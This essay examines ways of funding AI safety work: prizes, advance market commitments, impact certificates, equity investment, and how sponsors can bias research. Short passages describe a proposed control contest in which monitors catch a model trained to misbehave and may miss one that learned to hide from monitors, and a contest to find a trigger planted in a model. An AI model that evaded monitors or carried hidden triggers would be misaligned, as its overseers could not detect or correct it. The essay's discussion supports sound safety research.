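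| Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal | 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, $274,000 | New ideas and contributors, but no solution |
| Future Fund project ideas competition, 2022 | $5,000 per idea | 6 winners and 15 honourable mentions | The fund closed within the year |
| Future Fund worldview prize, 2022 | $15,000 to $1.5 million | No awards | The fund closed before the deadline |
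| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | Up to $250,000 | 11 third prizes, no first or second prizes | Several of the winning effects reversed in larger models |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Up to $50,000 per essay | First prizes of $50,000, second prizes of $37,500 | Detailed criticism of the funder's views |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | $250,000 | 3 first prizes of $50,000 and 5 smaller awards | New tests for AI risks |

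Paul Christiano funded the AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded written work on alignment. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano declared the first round a success and tripled its prize money from the planned $5,000. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries for the four rounds, which paid $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000. The same page gives a total of $50,000, but the four payments add up to $60,000.

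Average winnings per entry rose from $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last. People could not know in advance how few rivals they would have, but if money had been the main attraction, the rise should have brought some of them back. Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* announced the end of the prize. In the comments, one of the organisers wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger attraction, and it shrank as entries fell.

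Readers disagreed about whether the prize had produced any research that would not have happened anyway. One former entrant lost interest because the winners seemed to be established people who would have done the work regardless. But Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round, said that without the prize she would probably not have written her entry, or would have written it much later. Mowshowitz and Slepnev considered it a much more accessible account of her research agenda. Another winner had developed his idea in his spare time while studying and working on molecule design. These cases suggest that the prize prompted some people to write up and extend their ideas, which is useful but does less than funding a research career.

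One reader blamed the short commitment, arguing that nobody will start a six-month project in the hope of winning a prize that may end after any round. He thought the first rewards would inevitably go to established researchers, and that others would need to see a steady stream of prizes before they changed their plans. The organiser instead concluded from the comments that beginners need small, gradual rewards more than a competition with a few winners, and that paying for study and mentoring might work better.

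Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to make a theoretical problem easier to judge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training an AI system to answer honestly when it knows the answer, even if a human would believe something else. ARC had described situations in which every method it knew would fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a method that worked in all of these situations, so that ARC would have to invent a new one to make it fail. An entrant could win without solving the problem, and ARC also paid for good counterexamples.

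This gave theorists something close to a test, although ARC warned that the rules were not fully precise and that it would decide the awards at its discretion. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in prizes for eight people from an early batch of 30 proposals. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, below the $50,000 maximum. It later focused on a different open problem that it considered central to ELK. The contest did not produce a solution, but ARC had mainly wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to contribute, and the 32 winning proposals are some evidence that they did.

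The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Entrants in the first round got feedback and could submit an improved version in the second. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes, which at $5,000 each would have cost about a fifth of the prize money, and kept the rest.

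Their restraint looks wise in light of later results. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks on larger models, and on six of them performance fell at first and then rose again. A single worked example in the prompt flattened or reversed the decline in every task. A sponsor that had promised $100,000 to whoever found the steepest decline would have paid for an effect that might disappear in the next model. The tasks were still useful, because researchers needed them to discover the reversal.

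Two funders have offered prizes for arguments that would change their minds. In September 2022 the Future Fund promised up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially shifted its published probabilities about advanced AI, but FTX collapsed before the fund could judge the entries. Open Philanthropy ran a contest with smaller prizes in 2023. One winning essay argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another put the chance that AI systems would deceive their trainers by default below 1 per cent.

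When a sponsor runs a contest for arguments against its own views, it also judges them. Entrants have reason to write what the judges will find persuasive, and judges who remain unconvinced may undervalue a sound objection. Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its AI views came from a forecasting tournament outside its contest, and gave the organisers a separate $75,000. The tournament had brought together many forecasters over months, and organising it just for a chance at an essay prize would have been a large gamble.

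The entry condition is easier to meet for quick ideas. The Future Fund (2022) offered $5,000 for each project idea it liked enough to publish, with a deadline only a week away. One reader compared the awards with votes on the forum where people had posted their ideas, and found that none of the three winning ideas posted there was among the 75 most popular. The judges may have chosen better than the voters, or votes may have depended on who posted first, but a sponsor cannot assume that public voting will agree with expert judges or replace them.

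Recent contests vary widely in cost. The Center for AI Safety, with money from Schmidt Sciences, spent $250,000 on SafeBench to encourage new benchmarks for AI risks. In 2026 Manifund offered only $500 and a bonus for the best essays on topics including how to spend the coming wave of donations. The contest's organiser had planned to choose three winners but liked the submissions enough to choose twelve.

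### Which research suits a prize?

Delaney sorts AI safety research by how precisely a sponsor could describe success.

| Research | Goal the sponsor could set | How judges could check it | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that verifies how data centres use their chips | A device that meets limits on cost and quality | Engineering tests and attempts to break it | Strong |
| AI control | A monitor that catches enough harmful actions within a computing budget | Test cases that entrants have not seen | Fairly good |
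| Interpretability | Finding something organisers have hidden in a model | Comparison with the known answer | Mixed |
| Alignment of very capable systems | Nobody can yet write one in detail | A panel's judgement | Weak |
| Policy | Nobody can write one in detail | Opinion, or events years later | Weak |

His best candidate is a device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Governments could use such devices to check that rivals were keeping an agreement to pause training. A sponsor could pay for a working prototype, or promise to buy a certain number of the devices.

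This proposal meets the first condition better than the others. An engineer can say what the device must do, how much it may cost and how much it may slow the chips. But the device also has to resist a government or company that wants to cheat, and no test can show that it will survive an attack nobody has thought of. A sponsor could set aside part of the prize money for people who break the winning design, and delay the last payment to the designers until the attackers have had a year to try.

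Verification hardware is also expensive to develop, and entrants may need access to advanced chips and help from a data centre's owner. The lunar prize had a clear goal but failed partly because teams could not raise enough money. A prize for verification hardware would probably need grants for prototypes, or milestone payments like those for carbon removal.

Control research assumes that an AI system may be working against its users and tries to limit the damage. Delaney imagines a contest in which entrants use a weaker model to build a monitor that catches harmful actions by a stronger model, which researchers have trained to misbehave. Judges could score the monitors automatically. But entrants could tune their monitors to that model's behaviour, so the organisers would have to keep other misbehaving models secret for the final test. Even a good score would be little evidence that a monitor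 could catch a system that had learned to hide from monitors.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has already had a small contest suited to a prize. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel planted a secret trigger in a model and offered $50,000 for finding it. The organisers knew the trigger, so they could easily check answers. But nobody plants the dangerous behaviour that researchers worry about most, and a method that finds planted triggers may miss it. Delaney adds that the field changes quickly, so a prize for one method may be out of date within a year. He cites the decline of sparse autoencoders, a once popular way of splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand.

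Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a prize. A sponsor could offer billions of dollars and have a diverse panel of researchers decide whether someone had solved the problem, but he would rather reward the many smaller advances that are likely to come first. A huge final prize would give each team a strong reason to keep those advances secret, and the ELK contest suggests that smaller awards can make progress visible. He also considers annual prizes for the best alignment papers, perhaps only for people outside the leading AI companies, because the money would matter more to them. However, judging the papers might take experts away from more useful work.

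He rejects prizes for policy work because judging an idea is often harder than thinking of it. This may be too sweeping for policies with observable results. SFF's prize for inspections between AI laboratories rewards an event that people can verify, even though arranging it takes negotiation rather than engineering. Essay contests can also find new policy writers, as long as the sponsor doesn't assume that the best essay proposes the best policy.

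Public prizes are a poor choice for sensitive subjects. A contest to find gaps in synthetic DNA screening would attract the right experts, but it would also invite strangers to look for ways to make a dangerous pathogen and reward them for writing down the method.

### Publicity matters more than the purse

Delaney thinks a prize would need good publicity, with an interesting problem and famous supporters. An experienced organiser replied that even people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants. Organisers have to approach likely candidates, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. He thought a large prize mattered surprisingly little. A popular blog's book review contest had been very good at finding writers, while some much larger prizes from Open Philanthropy had disappointed him.

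The evidence from farm machinery also supports this, since medals and the number of prizes had more effect than the size of each prize. But small prizes work best for things people can produce in an evening or a weekend. One reader of the AI Alignment Prize announcement argued that nobody had tried offering enough money. If prizes paid out regularly, a productive researcher might eventually be able to live on them. At $60,000 over four rounds, the AI Alignment Prize was far too small to test this, and so were most of its successors.

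Contests can also have benefits that their judges do not score. An editor who reads fifty essays may find someone to hire, and a winner can show the award to an employer or an immigration office. A sponsor looking mainly for talent should therefore want many entries from unknown people, even if none solves the stated problem.

### Paying with tomorrow's money

Delaney sees another advantage of prizes for donors who own fast-growing AI shares. They can keep the shares until somebody wins, whereas a grant requires money today. He thinks this could easily more than double what a gift can buy, and that more advanced AI might by then help with the judging.

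A comment on his essay points out that entrants also care about when they are paid. If they give up a return of r a year for t years, the entry condition becomes:

p × V / (1 + r)ᵗ ≥ c

In the example with twenty teams, suppose the prize is paid in a year, when the donor's shares will have doubled. If the teams could also have doubled their money, they need a purse of $8 million instead of $4 million. The donor still has to set aside $4 million today and gains nothing by waiting. If the teams could have earned only 10 per cent, a purse of $4.4 million is enough, and the donor needs to set aside only $2.2 million.

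Delaney's argument therefore works for donors who can earn much higher returns than researchers can, for example because they own private shares that others cannot buy. It is weaker when researchers have to borrow at high interest to take part. The shares may also lose value before anyone wins. Delaney advises sponsors to hold the prize in a reputable institution with little risk of bankruptcy. The Future Fund's contest lost its funding when its backer, FTX, went bankrupt.

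Another comment proposes a $1 billion prize with no technical goal. Ten juries would judge each of ten years, one jury a year for the following decade. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year it was judging. Payments would peak at $100 million in the eleventh year, when ten juries would meet, one for each year of the prize. Later juries could reward work that earlier ones had missed, and nobody would have to specify a solution to alignment.

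The sponsor would still have to choose juries whose values researchers could predict, or nobody would know what to aim for. Also, a researcher who did excellent work in 2027 might not win anything until 2037, and would need another source of income until then.

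## Can research results be bought or traded in a market?

A researcher waiting years for a prize jury's decision could sell part of any future reward to an investor now. Impact certificates apply this idea to charitable work in general. Private investors may also pay for research if a buyer commits in advance to purchasing the results (an advance market commitment), or if they can own shares in a company that sells the results. All of these arrangements need an eventual buyer, and AI safety has few natural customers.

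### How a vaccine commitment worked

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Three economists who helped design the scheme review its record in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020).

A vaccine maker that sells to poor countries faces a hold-up problem. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and can make 100 million doses at a further $2 each. The firm needs $3 a dose to break even. Once the factory is built, a buyer can offer $2.10, and the firm does better by accepting than by leaving the factory idle. A firm that expects this will build too small a factory or none at all. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) model an advance market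 commitment as a solution, because the donor fixes the terms before the firm invests.

The pneumococcal scheme combined a temporary top-up with a long-term price cap, known as the tail price. Gavi's *How it works* sets out the terms. Gavi is the partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries. Each firm promised to supply a number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it got a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the target, 200 million doses a year. Gavi paid out this share as an extra $3.50 on each of the firm's early doses. Pfizer and GSK each started with a promise of 30 million doses a year:

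Share of the fund: 30 / 200 × $1.5 billion = $225 million

Doses that earn the top-up: $225 million / $3.50 = 64 million, or 21% of the 300 million doses over ten years

Highest average price: $3.50 + ($225 million / 300 million) = $4.25

Each firm therefore earned up to $7 a dose while it was still paying for its factory, and at most $3.50 afterwards. Tying the top-up to capacity mattered because, if the donors had offered it to anyone who sold a dose, a firm without competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

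By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and the programme was distributing over 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved, and put the cost of a year of healthy life at about $83. They admit that these figures show the value of the vaccine, not of the commitment, because nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period with no such commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, but other differences between the two could explain this.

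The scheme is also weak evidence on whether a promise of customers can produce an invention, because a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000 and versions suited to poor countries were already in late trials. MSF, a medical charity, concludes in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the scheme did not speed up research. It adds that 82 per cent of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, and that shortages between 2012 and 2014 left an estimated 26 million children without the vaccine. In the comparison by Kremer and his co-authors, however, shortages of rotavirus vaccine were even more severe.

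MSF also thinks the donors paid too much, because they set the price without seeing the firms' costs. The economists had already acknowledged that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90, but they defended the original offer. The case for a generous price depends on how good the donor's other options are. If the donors could otherwise have bought a year of healthy life for $1,638, a $2 price would have been better only if the chance of the firms refusing was below 1.5 per cent. If they could have bought one for $150, they could have accepted a 25 per cent chance of refusal. An Indian manufacturer later joined, and Stop Pneumonia's *The promise of reduced dose pneumococcal vaccination for children* gives its current price as $1.55.

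### Buying carbon removal in advance

Frontier, a coalition of companies that buys carbon removal, uses a looser version of the same idea. It began in 2022 with a promise of about $1 billion. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), the new funding raised the total to $1.8 billion, and the buyers include Google, Stripe and Anthropic.

Frontier picks companies and negotiates with each one rather than offering a single price to every qualified supplier, so its staff still have to judge who is likely to succeed. Bebbington (2024) explains in *Publishing Frontier’s offtake agreement template* that suppliers can't rely on a general pledge until it becomes signed contracts for set quantities, prices and years. Frontier pays small teams $250,000 to $1.5 million up front, while larger contracts, of $10 million to $50 million, pay only on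 delivery. For example, Gulam (2026), in *Oman’s 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals*, reports a contract for 20,932 tonnes between 2028 and 2031, at about $559 a tonne, using a method that turns carbon dioxide into rock underground.

According to Frontier's *Progress* (2026), the coalition had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1.84 million tons of carbon removal by October 2026, an average of $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 per cent, more than two thirds of it since the previous November. Frontier warns that suppliers may never deliver some of the rest. Its larger contracts would not require it to pay for undelivered tons, but the climate would lose the benefit of their removal.

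Pneumococcal vaccine had obvious long-term customers, because health ministries wanted it at the tail price. Frontier is less sure who will buy carbon removal after its money runs out. Few people want to buy it unless a law makes them. cCarbon's *Frontier expands carbon removal commitment to $1.8 billion* reports that every new deal must have a path to demand created by regulation or government purchasing. Much AI safety work also has few likely buyers unless a law requires them to buy it.

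### Which safety goods could find buyers?

Sponsors could write a usable specification for some goods that reduce existential risk. The harder question is often who would order them.

| Good | What the contract could specify | Possible buyers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety audit of an AI model | Tests, access for the auditor, deadline | AI companies, insurers, governments | A company may prefer an auditor who finds little |
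| Hardware that protects models from theft | Resistance to listed attacks, cost, speed | AI companies, data centres, defence ministries | Attackers will try methods that are not on the list |
| Device that verifies how a data centre uses its chips | Accuracy, cost, resistance to tampering | Governments that have signed an agreement | There may be no agreement |
| Vaccine against a known pandemic threat | Effectiveness, price, monthly output | Health ministries | Most demand comes after an outbreak starts |

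Secure hardware looks most like the pneumococcal vaccine case. AI companies already have reason to protect models that are expensive to train, and a top-up payment could persuade a supplier to build a more secure product sooner. Audits are easy to buy but hard to specify. A contract can require an auditor to spend 500 hours on a model and run certain tests, but it can't require the auditor to notice a danger that nobody listed. Paying auditors more for each problem they find would make them report trivial ones.

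A developer's return depends heavily on demand. Suppose a verification device would cost $60 million to develop, with an even chance of success, and each unit would then cost $2,000 to make. Buyers would pay $3,000 per unit, and a sponsor promises another $5,000 on each of the first 20,000 units.

Earnings if it works and sells: ($3,000 + $5,000 − $2,000) × 20,000 = $120 million

Average earnings: 0.5 × $120 million = $60 million

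The firm just breaks even if it is sure of the orders. If it thinks there is only a one in four chance that governments will sign an agreement requiring the device, its average earnings fall to $15 million and it will not start. The sponsor could promise to buy all 20,000 units itself for $160 million. That might be worthwhile, since governments may be more willing to sign an agreement if a tested device already exists. But the sponsor would then lose the safeguard of paying only if governments order the device.

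In the vaccine scheme, recipient countries paid about $0.20 of the price of each dose. Kremer and his co-authors call such a copayment a market test, because the donors pay nothing if countries do not want the product. They think it matters most for inventions that are years away. A malaria vaccine might meet every requirement and still be useless if someone had wiped out the mosquitoes first, and a device built for today's chips might work perfectly but be useless in the data centres of 2030. A sponsor that requires buyers to pay even a tenth of the price would find out that they did not want the product before spending most of its money.

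Advance commitments do not suit alignment theory at all, because there is neither a specification nor a customer. Retroactive funding does without the specification.

### From a thought experiment to Optimism

Christiano (2014) proposed in *Certificates of impact* that anyone who does something good could issue a certificate for the deed and sell all or part of the certificate. People who use the system treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, so they should pay as much for it as they would, with hindsight, have paid to make the deed happen. In his example, investors finance a malaria vaccine in return for part of the certificate and sell their part to a philanthropist if the vaccine works.

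The main reason to involve a market is that an investor may know more than the funder about a project's chance of success. Suppose a project costs $1 million and a funder gives it a 10 per cent chance of success. Funding such projects with grants would cost the funder an expected $10 million for each success. An investor who has worked with the team puts the chance at 20 per cent. If the funder promises $6 million for success, the promise is worth $1.2 million to the investor, who therefore pays for the project. The funder then pays $4 million less for a success than it would expect to pay through grants. If the investor has misjudged the team, the investor loses the money.

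Christiano saw a problem with such a market, which is that buyers may pay for work that would have happened anyway. If the going price for a certain kind of cosmology result is $50,000, physicists who produce one as a by-product of other research can also charge $50,000. Paying them is worthwhile only if it leads people like them to publish more such results.

People have also disagreed about who should profit when a certificate rises in price. One suggestion was to let anyone buy a certificate by paying more than the last price. The old owner would get a refund, and the researcher would keep the increase. If the first buyer paid $1,000 and the second $10,000, the researcher would receive another $9,000. This rewards the person who did the work, but the first buyer can never make a profit, so they have no financial reason to back an unknown project early.

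In the first practical trial, described in *$10k of experimental EA funding*, Christiano and Grace planned to spend $10,000 during 2015 on certificates for finished projects, in ten rounds of $1,000. Sellers had to name the lowest sum for which they would undo the good their project had done. The buyers combined these prices with their own estimates in an auction designed so that sellers did best by naming honest prices. The buyers took less than half of each project's impact, so sellers kept a stake.

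A much larger sale in 2021 was closer to an ordinary donation. Noora Health, which trains the families of newborn babies in South Asia, auctioned a digital token, and the investor Paul Graham bought it for cryptocurrency worth about $5 million. Graham had supported the charity for years, and his money was for future work.

Optimism, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has taken retroactive funding furthest. Its founders and Vitalik Buterin argued in 2021 that people find it easier to agree on what has been useful than on what will be. The first round paid $1 million to 58 projects. The third, which ended in early 2024, distributed 30 million of the network's own tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, among 501 projects. Judging the projects was harder than funding them, because voters in the third round faced over 600 applications, many more than anyone could study. In the fourth round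 they voted on measures of use, such as the number of transactions, instead of on individual projects. This saved time but gave developers a reason to inflate the measures.

Optimism benefits from software that people use on its network, and the network records that use automatically. AI safety has no equivalent record. Optimism also paid builders directly, and in most cases no investor had financed the work beforehand. Network Goods' *Defining Impact Funding Systems (IFSs)*, which uses AI safety as an example, distinguishes scouts, who assess work before it is done, from auditors, who assess it afterwards. Retroactive rewards need only auditors, but a team without savings still needs someone to act as a scout and cover its living costs while it works.

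### Selling a share of an essay prize

In 2023, Manifund tried to attract investors who would scout for promising entries to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest by letting entrants sell shares of any prize they might win.

1. An essayist thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of each of three prizes, worth $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, and an 85 per cent chance of winning nothing. Her average winnings are 0.05 × $112,500 = $5,625.
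2. She values the entry slightly lower, at $5,000, and sells an investor 20 per cent for $1,000.
3. She wins the $25,000 prize and pays the investor 20 per cent of it, or $5,000.
4. She ends up with $21,000, counting the original $1,000, and the investor makes a profit of $4,000.

Without a prize, she would have kept the $1,000 and the investor would have lost it. The investor's stake is worth $1,125 on average, a profit of 12.5 per cent, but there is an 85 per cent chance of losing everything. Few investors would take that risk on a single essay, but someone who bought shares in fifty could reasonably hope for a profit. Manifund itself offered $50 for 5 per cent of every serious entry, which values an entry at $1,000. With $225,000 in prizes and 225 entries, a buyer paying that price would break even on an entry of average quality.

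Certificates with a known prize and a known judge are the easiest to price. Even with these, only "accredited" investors, who must be wealthy or professionally qualified, could legally keep their profits. Manifund later let others invest if they gave any winnings to charity. These investors could still test their judgement, but they had less reason to spend weeks looking for neglected projects.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to finance his grants programme this way. His *Impact Markets* (2022) compares the system to venture capital, with "final oracular funders" who buy the impact of successful projects from investors. In a first round on forecasting in 2023, he was to be the final buyer, with a budget of $20,000. For a larger round in 2024, several charitable funds expressed interest in buying the certificates of successful projects but did not promise a budget.

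Investors demand a larger reward when they are unsure that a buyer will turn up. If they would back a project for a guaranteed $50,000, they need $100,000 when the chance of a buyer is only even. A funder that wants cheap private finance should therefore commit the money early, as a prize sponsor does, even if it decides later what to reward.

A more practical problem in the trials was that projects could get stuck with too little money. According to Manifund, its first design let investors buy certificates immediately, so a project that needed $10,000 might sell only $2,000 worth. In the 2024 round, investors made offers, and the sales went ahead only if the offers covered the project's minimum costs by a deadline. This arrangement, called an assurance contract, protects early investors from funding a project that has too little money to proceed, but it does not attract more investors.

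Supporters hope that certificates will also reduce the shortage of grantmakers. The team behind another early market argued that if one in ten projects succeeds, the final funder has only a tenth as many to evaluate. This is too optimistic for AI safety, where success is often a matter of opinion. Investors in the other nine projects would have a strong incentive to argue that theirs had succeeded too.

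### When harm costs the owner nothing

Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. A final buyer will pay 10 for the certificate if the project goes well and nothing if it goes badly.

Average effect on the world: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −20) = −5

Average value of the certificate: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = +5

The main objection to impact markets, set out in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022), is that an investor who cares only about profit will back a project that costs less than its expected payout, even if everyone agrees that the project is harmful on average. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work on extinction risk, because it can easily do harm by accident. A team might publish a dangerous experiment, or intensify the race between AI laboratories while trying to warn about it.

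Ordinary grants can also pay for harmful projects if one of many funders is careless, as with regranting. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argue that certificates make this worse, because the owner also gains from luck. The price depends on the most generous buyer who might appear, so careful buyers do little to lower it. The same bias affects the people who build these markets, because they could sell certificates for their own work if the market did well and would lose little if it did harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore want funders to pay for that work only in advance.

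Under the most developed remedy, final buyers pay for the smaller of two amounts, the good a project did and the good people could have expected from it when it began. Denis Drescher, one of the market builders, calls this "attributed impact" and discusses it in a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*. The project in the example had an expected value of −5, so its certificate would be worthless. But the rule works only if buyers follow it. If investors see a 40 per cent chance that someone will ignore it and pay 10 for a success, the certificate is still worth 0.4 × 5 = 2. Even careful buyers may misremember the odds, because a gamble that succeeded looks wiser afterwards.

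Another remedy is to require owners to put down a deposit, which they lose if the project does harm. A deposit of 10 would wipe out the average profit in the example, and one of 20 would make the owner bear the full cost. Deposits could work for modest harms that judges can see. They fail if the harm stays hidden for years or exceeds anything the owner could afford. They would also shut out researchers without savings.

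Compulsory insurance would let owners pay a premium instead of a large deposit, and would give insurers a reason to study the risks. In the example, the premium would have to be at least 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the project would not go ahead. However, no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and an insurer that expected one to bankrupt it could leave that risk out of its premiums.

Betting against a harmful project does not make the price of its certificates reflect the harm. Suppose the certificates have a 10 per cent chance of being worth $1 million and are otherwise worthless. Their fair price is $100,000, however much harm the project does in the other 90 per cent of cases. Anyone who sells borrowed certificates to push the price lower will lose money on average.

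The market builders answered that prizes and ordinary start-ups have the same flaw, and that abandoning certificates because of it would be an overreaction. They agreed not to run another contest that July and to set up a group to work on the risks. Their comparison is fair, but it also gives reason to worry about prizes and start-ups. The safest remedy so far is to refuse certificates for projects that could do serious harm. Someone has to decide which projects those are, so a careful impact market still needs a grantmaker to screen them. With that screening, certificates could reasonably pay for datasets, software and explanations of existing research, where a failure usually costs only money.

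### Companies that sell safety

Equity finance already raises far more money than certificates do. Investors buy shares in a company and make money if it earns profits or someone buys it at a higher price. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that 29 new AI research companies raised $23 billion over two years. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion. That is about eight times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, though Safe Superintelligence also spends its money on making AI more capable.

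Fewer than 35 per cent of the 29 companies had released a commercial product. Investors will evidently pay for years of research without revenue if they expect a large enough reward, so equity can give researchers more time than most grants do. Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so its investors profit if it builds one. If the result turned out unsafe, the problem would be the same as with certificates but on a much larger scale, because shareholders could lose no more than they had invested and everyone else would bear the remaining harm.

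Companies that sell tools or services to AI developers carry less of this risk, but customers influence their research. Suppose a monitoring tool costs $20 million to develop and reduces catastrophic risk by an amount worth $1 billion to the world. Customers capture 1.5 per cent of that benefit, so they will pay at most $15 million, and an ordinary investor will not fund it. If a different version reduced catastrophic risk much less but saved customers $50 million by stopping chatbots from leaking data, investors would finance that version instead, even if everyone in the company still cared about preventing extinction.

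The pull does little harm where customers suffer quickly and visibly from the same failures that worry safety researchers. AI companies pay Irregular, which raised $80 million in 2025, to test whether AI models can carry out or resist cyberattacks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which raised $15 million that year, audits AI agents and insures the businesses that use them. An insurer wants to prevent accidents it has to pay for, at least up to the size its policies cover.

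Interpretability is a less clear case. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and $150 million more in early 2026. Customers may want its methods to find hidden flaws or to improve models' performance, and the second use may earn more. Conjecture started as a for-profit alignment company in 2022 but later released a speech transcription product that had little to do with alignment. Customers have little reason to pay for evidence that they should delay a product. Companies also have a reason to keep their methods secret. Just over half of the 29 companies in Singh's article had published any code.

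Some funders invest as well as make grants. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, makes both grants and investments. Halcyon Futures, an American nonprofit that helps people start AI safety organisations, has a related venture fund. An investment can return money for the next project. If a donor invests $10 million in a safety company and gets back $7 million on average, the net cost is $3 million. Ignoring the wait for returns, the investment is then a better use of money than a $10 million grant if it does more than 30 per cent as much good.

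The comparison fails if other investors would have put up the same $10 million, because the donor has then changed only who owns the company, not what it does. A donor's money makes the most difference when a project is almost profitable enough to attract investors. For the monitoring tool, a donor could pay half of the $20 million cost and leave the $15 million in revenue to investors who pay the other half. In return, the donor can also ask for things customers would never pay for, such as publication of the test results or free use of the tool by outside researchers. The donor should get these terms into the contract before paying, because later shareholders will have little reason to agree to them.

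## Can researchers stay independent of the people who fund them?

Funding can influence which topics researchers study and who gets hired, and it can lead to self-censorship and the suppression of findings. A donor's contract can require a company to publish its test results, but that doesn't help if a researcher never runs a test because a funder might dislike the result.

Funders influence which topics are studied by choosing what to pay for. Every resulting paper may be honest and accurate, but questions without a funder go unanswered. Funders also influence hiring when an organisation chooses people its donors already respect, or avoids a candidate whose opinions might embarrass them. Researchers censor themselves when they drop a criticism because they expect to lose funding over it, even if the funder would not have minded. Suppression means blocking or altering an existing finding.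 It does the most damage to a single piece of research, but it tends to leave evidence, such as an earlier draft or an angry former employee's account, whereas self-censorship usually leaves none.

A funder can encourage self-censorship without asking for it. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to a researcher, citing public statements it found contrary to its values. Other grantees learned from this that they can lose a grant over what they say in public, even if the funder has no objection to their research results. Donors are entitled to choose whom they support, but using that right in this way can discourage grantees from speaking freely.

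### What medicine shows

The best evidence that funding shifts results comes from drug trials, because thousands of them cover similar questions and have named sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and device companies with studies that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Industry-sponsored compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
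|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70 to 0.98 | No rating given |

If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, these figures imply that about 76 of 100 company studies would. The interval for harms is too wide to show a difference in either direction.

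Cochrane found no difference between company studies and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Company studies more often had adequate blinding, which keeps people from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks for bias miss something. Part of the gap might have a cause other than bias, since a company has reason to abandon a weak drug before paying for a large trial. But that would not explain why the conclusions of company studies matched their own results less often.

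Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that "sponsorship" of drug trials usually means control. Between 70 and 75 per cent of the pharmaceutical industry's spending on trials goes to contract firms instead of independent researchers. Companies often design the trial, analyse the data and hire someone to draft the paper before an academic puts their name to it. They can quite properly, by the rules of good method, compare their product with a weak rival treatment or choose a dose that favours their own. They can also leave disappointing trials unpublished.

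This limits how far the medical figures apply to AI safety. A theorist with a grant from Coefficient Giving chooses her own methods and writes her own paper, and Coefficient has no product that the paper might help sell. The closest match to a company drug trial is an AI developer's own safety report on a model it is about to release. The next closest is a contractor's evaluation, if the developer chooses the tests and can edit the results.

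Even in medicine, a sponsor's interest does not always push results the same way. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about sponsorship in basic science than in clinical trials. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal experiments with statins, which lower cholesterol, showed larger benefits when industry had not sponsored them, the opposite of what clinical trials would suggest. Company-funded papers still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 other papers), though that difference could be due to chance.

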